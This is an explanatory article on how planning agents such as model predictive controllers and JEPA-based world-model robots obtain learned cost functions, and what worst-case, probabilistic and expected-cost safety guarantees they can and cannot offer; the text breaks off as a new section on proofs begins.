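# Learned cost functions in planning agents and their safety guarantees

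## Costs, constraints and kinds of guarantee in a planning agent

A planning agent uses a model to predict the outcomes of possible actions, then chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The cost is a single number that measures how bad an outcome is, such as fuel burnt, time lost, distance from a target, or a weighted sum of these. Controllers of this type run chemical plants, walking robots and miniature racing cars. Traditionally, engineers write the cost by hand and state the safety limits separately, as constraints, and they can often prove that the limits will hold. Many newer agents learn the cost, the constraints or the predictive model from data. This makes safety harder to prove, because a proof must cover every state the agent might reach, but training provides only examples.

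In the standard design, model predictive control (MPC), the agent plans over a short horizon, carries out the first action, then plans again from the new state. MPC came out of chemical engineering in the 1970s, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Engineers there could write temperature limits directly into the optimisation, and their processes were slow enough for the computers of the day to keep up. Robots now solve the same kind of problem tens or hundreds of times a second.

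### One planning cycle

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its state is the distance d to the wall and the speed v, and its action u is an acceleration, which cannot go below −5 m/s². A vehicle braking at a constant rate a from speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so this car, braking as hard as it can, stops in 400/10 = 40 m, which takes 4 seconds. The car replans every 0.1 s, in which time it covers 2 m at 20 m/s.

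1. Estimate the state. Sensors give noisy readings, and a filter combines them into an estimate of d and v.
2. Propose actions. The optimiser puts forward a sequence of accelerations, one for each of the next N time steps. N is the horizon.
3. Predict. The model computes the distance and speed that would follow at each step.
4. Score. The stage cost charges for each time step of the plan, here perhaps for lost speed and harsh braking. A terminal cost charges for the state in which the plan ends.
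5. Optimise. The optimiser adjusts the sequence, and goes back to predicting and scoring, until it finds the cheapest plan that respects the constraints or runs out of time.
6. Carry out the first action only, for 0.1 s.
7. Discard the rest of the plan, measure again and repeat.

In symbols, with x(k) for the predicted state k steps ahead, the problem solved in each cycle is:

```
minimise over u(0), ..., u(N−1):

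    ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ... + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + Φ(x(N))

subject to
    x(0)   = current state estimate
    x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))        (dynamics)
    g(x(k)) ≤ 0                   (constraints, at every predicted step)
    u(k) within the actuator limits
```

Here ℓ is the stage cost, Φ the terminal cost and f the model. For the car, g(x) = −d, so g(x) ≤ 0 means the distance d to the wall never drops below zero.

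How well an optimiser can solve this problem depends on the dynamics, constraints and cost. If the dynamics and constraints are linear and the cost is convex and quadratic, the problem is a convex quadratic program, and a solver can find the global minimum. With nonlinear models, a solver can usually find only a local minimum. Agents with neural-network models often search by sampling instead. For example, the planner in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) uses the cross-entropy method. For each decision it runs 30 rounds, and in each round it draws 300 candidate action sequences, keeps the best 30 and shifts its sampling towards them.

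The terminal cost approximates all cost beyond the planning horizon, and omitting it can leave the system unstable. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives a small example in which a system follows x(1) = a·x(0) + u with a > 1, so the state grows at every step without control. Suppose the controller plans one step ahead with the cost ½qx(0)² + ½ru². This cost does not depend on the next state, so the best action is always u = 0, and the state keeps growing however often the controller replans. With an added terminal cost ½s·x(1)², the best action makes the next state ar/(r+s) times the current one, so the state shrinks exactly when s > r(a−1). A good approximation of the future cost also permits a shorter horizon, as the survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

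Constraints have the same limitation. If the car is 35 m from the wall and plans only one second ahead, a plan to continue at full speed ends 15 m short of the wall, so every predicted state satisfies g(x) ≤ 0. But the car needs 40 m to stop, so it was already too late when the plan began. A longer horizon would catch this case, but *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states that no finite horizon by itself certifies safety for all future time. The usual remedy is to require each plan to end in an invariant set, a set of states where the system can remain forever under suitable control.

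### What a constraint does that a cost cannot

A planner adds its cost terms together, so other terms can outweigh any one of them. Suppose it adds 10 points for every metre by which a vehicle overruns a stop line and 10 points for every second of delay. If stopping properly takes one second longer than overrunning by half a metre, the planner chooses the overrun, which adds 5 points rather than 10. A penalty of 100 points per metre would reverse this choice, but with any finite penalty, a large enough reduction in other terms would make the planner choose the overrun again.

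A hard constraint is a limit that every accepted plan must satisfy, so the optimiser rejects any plan that breaks it, however low the plan's cost. A soft constraint is a limit that a plan may break, with a penalty added to its cost. Engineers write it with a slack variable s ≥ 0, replacing g(x) ≤ 0 with g(x) ≤ s and adding a penalty such as ρ₁s + ½ρ₂s² to the stage cost. Lee describes a positive slack as a planned violation of the original requirement, and warns that softening a collision constraint changes what it means for a plan to be acceptable.

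A drawback of hard constraints is that sometimes no plan satisfies them. With the car at 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall, the hard-constrained problem has no solution, so the optimiser returns nothing useful. The soft version still returns a plan. If the penalty on overrun is high enough, the car brakes fully and hits the wall at 10 m/s (since 400 − 2·5·30 = 100) instead of 20. A real controller with hard constraints therefore needs a specified fallback for when the problem is unsolvable. The review *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, though they require accurate models, solvable optimisation problems and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour. It considers soft constraints suitable for exploration in simulation, for limits that express preferences, and for violations from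 which the system can recover.

The optimiser enforces a hard constraint g(x(k)) ≤ 0 only on predicted states at the sampling instants. The real car may still violate it between those instants, or at them if the prediction is wrong.

### Learned functions, latent states and world models

A learned function is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which training sets so that the outputs fit a set of examples. Planning agents often use three kinds. An encoder turns raw sensor data, typically an image, into a list of numbers called the latent state. A world model replaces f and predicts the next state, usually a latent one, from the current state and an action. The third kind computes the cost or the constraint.

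In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) built an agent of this type whose task is to move a simulated ball to a position shown in a goal image. A pretrained general-purpose encoder cuts each image into 256 patches and turns each patch into 1,280 numbers, so the latent state has 327,680 entries. The world model predicts how an action changes these entries. The cost of a plan is the mean squared difference between its predicted final latent state and the latent state of the goal image. The agent carries out the first action and replans.

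Nobody trained that cost, since a mean squared difference is a fixed formula. But its inputs come out of a trained encoder, and so the behaviour it favours depends on what the encoder happens to represent. For this reason the term "learned cost" here covers both any cost term fitted to data and any fixed cost term whose input is a learned latent state. (LeCun's proposed architecture for autonomous machines, which Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, summarise, pairs a hard-wired cost with a trained one and plans over both with a learned world model.)

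In one of Mylonas and Spyropoulos's two test environments, a wall with a doorway separates two rooms. A ball just across the wall from the goal looks much like a ball at the goal, so its cost can be low even though the route to the goal leads away through the door. The agent reached the goal in 21 of 25 trials that started in the goal's room and in 6 of 25 that started in the other room. Mylonas and Spyropoulos then trained a small extra network, on the agent's own runs, to transform the latent states before the cost compares them, without changing the encoder or the world model. Success from the other room rose to 24 of 25. Since only the cost had changed, it must have caused most of the earlier failures, and avoiding them did not require better predictions.

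A latent state is not guaranteed to contain the information that safety requires. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. In their hypothetical example, a robot approaches an obstacle hidden from view. If the latent state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and a delay in execution may leave too little time to stop. A latent state can also contain too much information. In *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, a plain latent planner pushed a T-shaped block into place in 72.2% of trials when the scene had a single appearance, but in 9.1% when it had 24. A modified model succeeded in 77.2% of trials with the same 24 appearances, so the variation did not make the task itself impossible.

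Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent meets in use and those in the training data. Training constrains a learned function only near its examples. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, therefore expect a learned safety score to be less accurate in regions that the training data represents poorly. A learned cost can still be useful under shift. When Mylonas and Spyropoulos moved the wall and the doorway to places absent from the extra network's training, the adapted cost correctly ranked pairs of positions by travel distance 85.8% of the time, against 71.9% for the original cost. But this was a mild shift within one simple simulated world.

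### What different guarantees promise

"Safe" can mean several things in this literature, depending mostly on whether a claim covers every disturbance, most runs, an average, or a list of tests. In the table, c is the safety cost at each step, and the designer chooses the numbers δ, B and α.

| Kind | What it promises | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | g(x(k)) ≤ 0 at every step, for every disturbance in a stated set W | Violations under disturbances outside W |
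| Probabilistic | With probability at least 1−δ, g(x(k)) ≤ 0 at every step of a run | A violation, of any severity, in a share δ of runs |
| Expected-cost | The expected total of c over a run is at most B | Many violations in a few runs, if the other runs are clean |
| Average-coverage | Over a long time, prediction errors exceed their stated margin in about a share α of steps | Errors bunched together at the worst moment |
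| Test results only | Nothing beyond the observed successes and failures | Anything in untested situations |

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) uses a coarser scale with three levels, in which constraints are guaranteed to hold, hold with some probability, or are only encouraged. It puts both penalty terms and limits on expected total cost in the lowest level. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) makes finer distinctions, with seven formulations.

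A worst-case guarantee is the strongest of these for disturbances within its set W. It also gives a probabilistic guarantee if the disturbances can be shown to stay within W with probability 1−δ. For the guarantee to hold, W has to include the disturbances that actually occur, such as a gust or a wet patch, but a large W may leave the agent with no permitted plan.

The first thing to check in a probabilistic guarantee is whether the probability applies to each step or to the whole run. Lee cautions that a limit on the chance of violation at one step does not automatically apply to all steps together. If each of 100 independent steps is safe with probability 0.99, the whole run is safe with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the steps are not independent, that probability could be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

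Guarantees also differ in where the randomness comes from. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) certifies the probability that a controller meets its specification, and the certificate itself holds with a separate probability, the confidence 1−δ, over the random draw of the data used to design the controller. A reader needs both probabilities to interpret the guarantee. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a method that sets an error margin from past errors, to draw a tube around a predicted trajectory that contains the whole real trajectory with probability at least 1−α. This guarantee covers a new trajectory that is statistically interchangeable with the calibration trajectories, but not all the candidates a planner examines at once. That is a problem for planning, which involves examining many candidates and selecting one.

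The expected-cost form comes from the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a decision problem in which the agent maximises reward while its expected total safety cost stays within a budget. Let c be 1 at an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, with no discounting of later steps, and set the budget at 0.1 per trip. One unsafe step in every tenth trip meets this budget. So do ten unsafe steps in every hundredth trip. The budget does bound the chance of a trip with any unsafe step, through an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use:

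```
Pr(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]
```

A limit on the expected number of violations per trip also limits the probability of an unsafe trip, because the count is at least 1 whenever anything goes wrong. A budget of 0.1 therefore keeps the share of unsafe trips at or below 10%, while a budget of 5 doesn't limit it at all. Many applications use budgets above 1, or costs that measure something other than a count, so their budgets don't provide this guarantee. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) makes a similar criticism of CMDP methods, arguing that limiting expected cumulative cost is an indirect way to control the probability of reaching an unsafe state and is often hard to make work.

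Average-coverage guarantees are attractive because they can hold under distribution shift, by widening the error margin after each miss. Huriot and colleagues use one to decide when a learned safe policy should take over from the policy that pursues the task, and they call the result a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard one. The car shows why the guarantee is soft. At ten decisions a second, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps, so α = 0.05 allows about 1,800 misses. A full stop from 20 m/s takes 40 steps, so the misses could fill every step of 45 emergency stops and the average would still be met. The guarantee from Huriot and colleagues also applies to errors in a learned safety score, and the one in *When World Models Lie* (2026) to errors in predicted latent states. Deriving a collision rate from either takes an additional argument.

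Test results provide evidence but no guarantee. With its adapted cost, the ball-moving agent reached the goal in 49 of 50 trials across both rooms. If those trials were sampled independently from the situations the agent meets in use, the result would still be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 9% at 95% confidence. Ruling out rare accidents by testing alone takes far more trials.

### The assumptions underneath

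Brunke and colleagues observe that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure built into the formal problem. In a planning agent, those assumptions concern the model, the state estimate and the specification, and any of them may fail to hold for the car.

The 40 m figure assumes braking at 5 m/s². On a slippery road that allows only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 m and hits the wall, even though its plan was provably safe under the model. Model errors also tend to grow along the horizon, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes, particularly when a robot slips or strikes something, so the later steps of a plan are less reliable than the earlier ones. Even with a correct model, the state estimate can be wrong. If the speedometer reads 20 m/s but the true speed is 22 m/s, the stopping distance is 48.4 m rather than 40 m.

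The specification consists of the function g and the set of states that count as unsafe. For the car, g includes only one wall, so a proof based on it doesn't cover a cyclist or a second wall. When engineers write g by hand, other people can at least read it and notice the omission. In the latent-space systems that Huriot and colleagues build on, a trained classifier defines the unsafe states. A proof that the agent never enters a state the classifier marks as unsafe can then be correct even if the car hits a wall, provided the classifier marked that state as safe.

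## Where the cost comes from in control engineering and in learned agents

In conventional MPC an engineer chooses the cost, usually a quadratic one:

```
ℓ(x, u) = xᵀQx + uᵀRu
```

Here x is the deviation from the desired state, u is the control effort, and Q and R are matrices of weights. If both matrices are diagonal, the formula is a weighted sum of squares. For a car that should stop at a line, it becomes q₁e² + q₂v² + ru², where e is the distance from the line, v the speed and u the acceleration. Engineers often start with Bryson's rule, which sets each weight to one over the square of the largest acceptable value. An engineer who would accept an error of 1 m, a remaining speed of 0.5 m/s and an acceleration of 2 m/s² gets weights of 1, 4 and 0.25. Each term then equals 1 at its limit, which puts quantities with different units on the same scale.

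Only the ratios between the weights affect behaviour. Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies every plan's cost by ten, so the same plan still has the lowest cost. To tune the ratios, the engineer runs the controller in simulation, checks the overshoot and how harshly it brakes, changes a ratio and tries again. (An automatic search such as Bayesian optimisation can do this tuning instead, even for stage costs computed by neural networks.) Other engineers can read the finished formula and see what it penalises.

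The terminal cost needs no tuning if the model is linear, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k). Without constraints, the lowest possible cost of running the system for ever from state x is xᵀPx, where P solves the Riccati equation:

```
P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA
```

The equation sets the cost from now on equal to the cost of this step plus the cost from the next state on, given the best action. With Φ(x) = xᵀPx as the terminal cost, a plan over a short horizon is as good as an infinitely long one, provided that the best continuation beyond the horizon breaks no constraint. In Lee's one-variable example, where the state grows by a factor a at each step without control, the equation reduces to s = q + a²rs/(r+s). With a = 1.2 and q = r = 1, the terminal weight s is about 1.95, and the controller shrinks the state to 41% of its size at every step. If the weight on control effort is ten times larger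 (r = 10), s is about 6.86 and the state shrinks only to 71%.

### Costs inferred from behaviour

People can often demonstrate a task that they can't describe in numbers, such as driving considerately. Inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning search for a cost under which recorded behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes the cost as known and infers constraints by looking for places that the demonstrators avoided even though going through them would have had a lower cost.

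All these methods have an identifiability problem: many different costs fit the same data. A cost of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every plan equally good. Adding φ(next state) − φ(current state) to the cost of each step, for any function φ of the state, also leaves the best route between two points unchanged, because the additions sum to φ(end) − φ(start) on every route. But an MPC planner with a short horizon compares plans that stop partway and can end at different states x(N), so the φ(x(N)) term can change which plan it chooses. Two costs that fit the demonstrations equally well can therefore make an agent behave differently.

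The most serious ambiguity for safety is whether a region is forbidden or only unattractive. Suppose a robot learns from recordings of a warehouse worker carrying boxes from a shelf to a door. The direct route is 10 m long and crosses a painted zone, while the route around the zone is 14 m. The worker goes around on all 20 recorded trips. If the worker minimises distance plus a penalty w for entering the zone, w must be at least 4 m. The recordings are equally consistent with a ban on entering the zone, and a robot that learned either explanation would take the same route as the worker.

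Suppose a pallet blocks the robot's usual way around a zone, leaving a 10 m path through the zone or a 30 m detour. A robot that learned a ban on entering the zone takes the detour, while one that learned a penalty of w = 6 crosses the zone because 10 + 6 is less than 30. Crossing is sensible if the zone is a puddle, but dangerous if a heavy machine swings its arm there.

More recordings of the same kind barely help distinguish a finite cost from a ban. Inverse reinforcement learning commonly assumes that people choose imperfectly, taking a route with probability proportional to e^(−cost). With w = 10, the worker would go round with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or 99.75%, and would go round on all 20 trips with probability 95%. Under a ban that probability is 100%, so the evidence favours the ban by a factor of only 1.05. The fit also keeps improving as w grows, so any finite value of w the method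 returns depends on the assumptions added to stop it growing.

Recordings from other situations help more. If the worker also accepts the 30 m detour, w must be at least 20. But a finite set of detours can only raise this lower limit, not establish a ban. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning does return a ban, because it assumes that the worker cares only about distance and constraints, so it would also ban the puddle. The recordings also don't determine the extent of the forbidden region, since a ban on a one-metre-wide strip across the direct route explains the 20 trips as well as a ban on the whole zone. An engineer can ask the worker and write down the right constraint in a minute.

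### LeCun's cost module

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, lists four ways to give an agent its behaviour. Designers can program it directly, write an objective for the agent to minimise, train the agent to copy an expert's actions, or infer an objective from those actions by inverse reinforcement learning. He prefers a written objective to programmed behaviour, because it takes less work to design and lets the agent adapt when conditions change. The architecture he proposes, which he presents as a plan for research and not as a working system, adds a trained cost to a written one:

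```
C(s)  = IC(s) + TC(s)
IC(s) = u₁·IC₁(s) + ... + u_k·IC_k(s)     (intrinsic cost, fixed)
TC(s) = v₁·TC₁(s) + ... + v_l·TC_l(s)     (critic, trained)
```

The agent looks for the action sequence whose predicted states have the lowest total C. LeCun calls this cost "energy" and describes it as the agent's discomfort.

Each submodule of the intrinsic cost gives the agent one drive. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms that penalise excessive force, dangerous heat, chemicals or voltages, high power consumption and a low battery. Other terms could reward a legged robot for standing up, make human pain unpleasant to the agent, or encourage curiosity. Neither learning nor outside modification may change the intrinsic cost, so that the agent's behaviour cannot drift in a bad direction.

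A further module, the configurator, changes the weights u and v so that the agent can concentrate on different subgoals at different times. LeCun recommends adjusting the intrinsic cost only by reweighting its terms, since more complex changes could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". But reweighting is already powerful, because a submodule for excessive force has no effect if its weight is zero, even though the submodule itself is unchanged. LeCun leaves open how the configurator should learn to choose subgoals, and he calls the module the most mysterious part of the proposal.

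The critic predicts future intrinsic cost, so the agent doesn't have to run the world model far ahead. During planning, the agent stores triplets in memory, each with a time τ, the state at that time and its intrinsic cost. To train the critic, it retrieves a past state together with the intrinsic cost recorded δ steps later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error:

```
‖ IC(s at τ+δ) − TC(s at τ) ‖²
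```

This gives the critic the same role as the terminal cost from the Riccati equation. Unlike the Riccati solution, which is exact for its model, the critic depends on what the memory contains. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average, which dilutes rare disasters. Suppose the memory holds 100 visits to the top of a staircase. The later intrinsic cost was 0 after 99 of them and 500 after the other, when the robot fell. The best prediction is 5, so the planner will go near the stairs whenever doing so lowers the cost elsewhere by more than 5. LeCun mentions that a critic could predict the whole distribution of future costs, which would preserve the information about the fall.

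The average also reflects how the agent behaved in the past. If it always walked slowly near the stairs, the memory contains no falls, and the critic will rate the top of the staircase as harmless even when a plan has the agent run across it.

### Fixed formula, learned input

Descriptions of this architecture differ on whether its cost is learned. Dawid and LeCun write that the cost function is known and that the key difference from classical MPC is the learned world model. LeCun writes that "the world model and the cost function are learned" when comparing his planning procedure with classical optimal control.

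Part of the difference comes from what Dawid and LeCun mean by "known". They are contrasting the design with reinforcement learning, in which rewards come from the environment and the agent has to try an action to find out its reward. In LeCun's design, the agent has the cost function itself and can compute how changing an action would change the cost, without acting. This is true whether the cost function is a trained critic or a hand-written formula.

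The other part concerns the intrinsic cost. Its formula is fixed, but a trained perception module estimates its input state s, or a trained world model predicts it. A term that penalizes dangerous heat could use a thermometer reading directly if it only scored the present, but to score a plan, it needs the temperature from a predicted latent state. Training doesn't determine which number in that state represents temperature, because swapping two of the numbers in both the encoder and the predictor would leave the predictions equally accurate. If engineers retrain the encoder, a fixed formula that used to measure temperature may measure something else. They can freeze the encoder or train a small network to extract the temperature, but what the "hard-wired" cost measures still depends on training.

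The intrinsic cost is fixed by design, but its input s is learned, and the critic itself is learned. Even a proof about the intrinsic cost therefore depends on the accuracy of s.

### Guardrail objectives

In later talks, LeCun made safety a separate part of the cost. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), the slides of a lecture at MIT, divides the cost into a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and a guardrail objective, which he defines as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The task cost applies to the final predicted state, and the guardrail costs apply to every state along the way. In a version for dialogue systems, the agent plans the content of an answer using guardrail costs for factuality, toxicity and style, and a decoder then turns that content into words. In a hierarchical version, every level of planning has its own guardrails.

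The MIT slides conclude that guardrail objectives can make such systems safe. LeCun (2024) made a stronger claim at Harvard the following spring, calling them "safe by construction" in *Objective-Driven AI*, which other researchers dispute. Both sets of slides also list unsolved problems, including how to learn cost modules by inverse reinforcement learning and how to prevent bad plans where the world model is inaccurate.

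LeCun describes the guardrail modules as implementing constraints, but the agent in his diagrams minimises objectives, and the slides include no test that rejects a plan outright. A guardrail with a finite cost is therefore only a soft constraint. A guardrail that returned an infinite cost for every unsafe state would act as a hard constraint. But LeCun wants every cost to be differentiable, so that the planner can follow its slope towards better actions, and a function that jumps from zero to infinity doesn't provide that slope.

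### Distance to a goal image

The largest planning agent to come out of this programme has a much simpler cost. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, trained a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model that predicts the latent representation of missing or future parts of a video instead of their pixels. Its encoder has up to a billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and the arm's movements. The videos had no reward or success labels.

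To give the robot a task, a person supplies an image of the goal. The cost of a plan is the L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences, between the predicted final representation and the representation of the goal image:

```
E(u₁, ..., u_T) = ‖ P(u₁, ..., u_T; current state) − z_goal ‖₁
```

Each representation has 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, about 360,000 in all. The cross-entropy method searches for the actions with the lowest E.

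Assran and colleagues tested the agent on arms in two laboratories that were absent from the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The arm reached a target position every time. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations, placed the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%. For picking and placing, people supplied two intermediate goal images as well as the final one, which LeCun's configurator is supposed to do. The agent switched between the images after a fixed number of steps.

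The energy was useful but inexact. When Assran and colleagues plotted it over possible movements in one reaching test, the minimum was at a movement about half as long as the correct one. Replanning can make up for such an error when the task is to reach a point, since the arm can take more steps. Performance also depended on the camera's position, which they chose after trying several by hand. The agent took 16 seconds to choose each action, using ten rounds of search with 800 candidate actions per round.

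This energy has no safety term, such as one for collisions, force or the presence of people, and it scores only the end of the predicted plan. A movement that knocks over a glass on the way has the same energy as one that avoids it, if both end in the same predicted representation. The planner caps each action at about 13 cm of movement because larger actions were rare in the training data and the model predicts them less reliably. This hard limit does not constrain the action's effects. Compared with LeCun's proposal, V-JEPA 2-AC has the task objective but no intrinsic cost, critic or guardrail.

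Encoder training can make a large difference to a distance cost of this kind. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the squared distance between 192-dimensional latent states and compared two ways of training the encoder in simulation. In one, a small network had to recover the action from two successive latent states. In the other, a second network also had to recover measured positions and velocities. The additional training raised success from 63% to 85% on moving a jointed arm to a target and from 83% to 98% on pushing a block, although the planner used the same cost formula throughout. Better predictions may account for part of the gain, since the world model learned from the same objectives. The planner has no constraints on predicted states either.

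### Costs trained to measure progress

The latent distance to a goal can be small just because the current state looks like the goal, as happened when a wall separated the ball from its goal. Several groups have therefore trained the cost to measure how many steps remain.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, charged one unit for every step spent away from the goal, and trained the encoder so that the distance between two latent states approximates the total charge for travelling from one to the other, with later steps discounted. The technique, implicit Q-learning, looks at one recorded step at a time, from s to s′, and computes an error:

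```
error = −1 + γ·V(s′, g) − V(s, g),    where V(s, g) = −‖E(s) − E(g)‖
```

The discount γ is slightly below 1, and the −1 becomes 0 once s is the goal g. A positive error means the step turned out better than expected. Training weights the squares of positive errors by a number close to 1 and those of negative errors by a number close to 0, so V moves towards the best continuation found in the data rather than the average one. V can therefore learn good routes from random wandering. It also becomes too optimistic when outcomes depend on chance, because the method cannot separate a lucky outcome from a good choice. Destrade and colleagues acknowledge this bias in random environments. It is bad for safety because the bad outcomes of a gamble carry the least weight.

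Destrade and colleagues trained on 1,000 random trajectories per environment. Their best version used a quasi-distance, which can depend on the direction of travel between two states. In a task with a wall and a door, it succeeded in 71% of trials with small movements and 96% with larger ones, against 55% and 89% for the better of two JEPAs trained only on prediction. In mazes, it succeeded in 63% of trials, against 54% for the prediction-trained model, but with 80 trials this difference could be due to chance. The version with an ordinary distance succeeded in only 49% of maze trials. They suspect that the learned values are least accurate far from the goal, where the training data are sparse and the discounted cost hardly changes from one state to the next.

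*Progress-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) used a more direct signal. It trained a cost on demonstration logs without rewards to predict the number of steps between two moments of the same run, so the target for steps 12 and 20 is 8. For pairs from different runs, training pushes the cost above a minimum. The cost has a symmetric part and a directed part, so going from A to B may have a higher cost than going back. The step count is only an upper limit on the true distance, because the demonstrator may have taken a roundabout route.

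In Two-Room, another navigation task with a wall and a door, this mined cost succeeded in 100.0% of trials, against 97.4% for LeWorldModel, the JEPA on which Bai and Xiong built. The same trained model succeeded in 99.0% when it planned with plain latent distance. So about 1.6 of the 2.6 points gained came from the new training's effect on the latent states, and 1.0 from planning with the mined cost. The evaluation protocol makes a larger difference than either, since Liu and colleagues quote a published figure of 87% for LeWorldModel on the same task. A comparison with the true shortest routes is more informative. The mined cost had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the number of steps needed, and latent distance only 0.28.

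Tracking progress more accurately did not always make a cost better for planning. When the task was to push a T-shaped block into place, the mined cost again tracked elapsed time more closely than latent distance did, but the agent succeeded in 69.0% of trials with the mined cost, against 86.0% with latent distance. Out of 50 episodes, the mined cost led to about 14 failures after the agent had touched the block, and latent distance led to 6. Bai and Xiong attribute the difference to fine geometric detail that latent distance preserves and the agent needs near contact. They therefore plan with the mined cost for navigation and reaching and with latent distance for manipulation, so a person still chooses which cost the agent minimises, even when one is learned from logs.

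Two other designs learn from the planner's own attempts. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained their adapter to give later observations in a successful run a lower cost than earlier ones, and also used rankings inferred from failed runs. In the two-room world this took 6,121 runs, of which 400 failed. In a U-shaped maze, the adapted cost raised success from 82% to 96%. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) describes a learned cost that scores every step of a predicted path, using the latent state, the change to the next state, the offset from the goal and the time. This is closer to an engineer's stage cost than the endpoint distances are. After each round of training, the current model attempts 200 tasks with a planner that scores only endpoints, to find failures for training the path cost.

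All of these costs measure time, order or similarity. A route past a hazard has a low cost if it is short, unless the demonstrators happened to avoid the hazard. In that case the warehouse problem returns, because we can't tell from their detours whether the hazard was forbidden or merely unattractive.

### Predicted rewards and values

An older family of agents learns its cost from rewards. TD-MPC, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos summarise it, plans over a short horizon in a learned latent space and adds a value estimate for everything beyond. Its successor TD-MPC2 keeps this structure. The planner looks for the actions that maximise

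```
r̂(z₀, u₀) + γ·r̂(z₁, u₁) + ... + γᴺ·V̂(z_N)
```

where r̂ is a network that predicts the reward of one step and V̂ one that predicts the total reward from the last state on. With the signs reversed, r̂ takes the place of the stage cost ℓ and V̂ that of the terminal cost Φ, so the agent learns both parts of the engineer's cost as well as the model.

A person usually writes the reward as a formula based on the simulator's true state. The agent receives only the resulting numbers, and r̂ learns to reproduce them from latent states. Bai and Xiong point out that TD-MPC learns its reward and value predictions through online interaction. Such an agent has to visit a state, or states like it, to learn from experience that its reward is very low. Dangerous states that it never visited get whatever value the network extrapolates.

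Dreamer instead uses its learned reward to train an actor, a network that chooses actions directly, on trajectories imagined by the world model. According to *ARYA* (2026), which presents a rival world model, DreamerV3 consists of an encoder, a recurrent model of the dynamics, a decoder, a reward predictor and an actor-critic pair, and handles more than 150 tasks with one algorithm. Dreamer does not search over action sequences at each decision, so engineers have no optimisation problem at that point to which they could add a constraint. Any hard limit has to come from a separate component that checks the actor's choice.

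### Adding constraints, and the designs compared

Some recent work restores explicit constraints around a learned model. *JEPA-Shield* keeps a JEPA world model frozen and trains two more models on top of it. One decodes unsafe areas from the current image, and the other translates imagined latent trajectories into physical motion. A shield then checks the motion against limits expressed in physical terms. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) builds the constraints into an MPC problem in the latent space of LeWorldModel. In both designs, the optimiser or shield treats the limits as hard constraints, but whether the robot respects them depends on trained networks, so the guarantees are probabilistic.

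| Design | Fixed | Learned | Training data | Hard constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed MPC | Q, R and constraints; terminal cost calculated | Nothing in the cost | None for the cost | Yes |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Form of the cost | Cost | Demonstrations | No |
| Inverse constrained reinforcement learning | Cost or reward | Constraints | Demonstrations | Inferred |
| LeCun's proposal | Intrinsic cost submodules | Encoder, world model, critic | Observation, plus stored states and costs | None specified; guardrails are cost terms |
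| V-JEPA 2-AC (Assran and colleagues) | L1 distance | Encoder, world model | Internet video; under 62 hours of robot video | Cap on action size only |
| Value-guided JEPA (Destrade and colleagues) | Distance formula, one unit per step | Encoder trained as a value function, world model | Random trajectories | No |
| Progress-JEPA (Bai and Xiong) | Choice of cost for each task | Encoder, world model, step-count cost | Demonstration logs without rewards | No |
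| TD-MPC2 | Reward formula outside the agent | Encoder, world model, reward, value | The agent's own trials | Action limits only |
| DreamerV3 | Reward formula outside the agent | Encoder, world model, reward, critic, actor | The agent's own trials | No |
| *JEPA-Shield* | Physical limits | World model, motion and geometry decoders | Not specific to the cost | Yes, in a separate shield |
| *Pixels to Proofs* | Robust MPC formulation | Encoder, world model | Camera images | Yes, in latent space |

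## Proofs of constraint satisfaction when the model is known

If the model is accurate, an engineer can prove that a planning agent will never violate its constraints. The proof depends on which plans the agent may accept, not on how it ranks them, so it holds for almost any cost function. However, constraining each predicted state is not enough to guarantee this.

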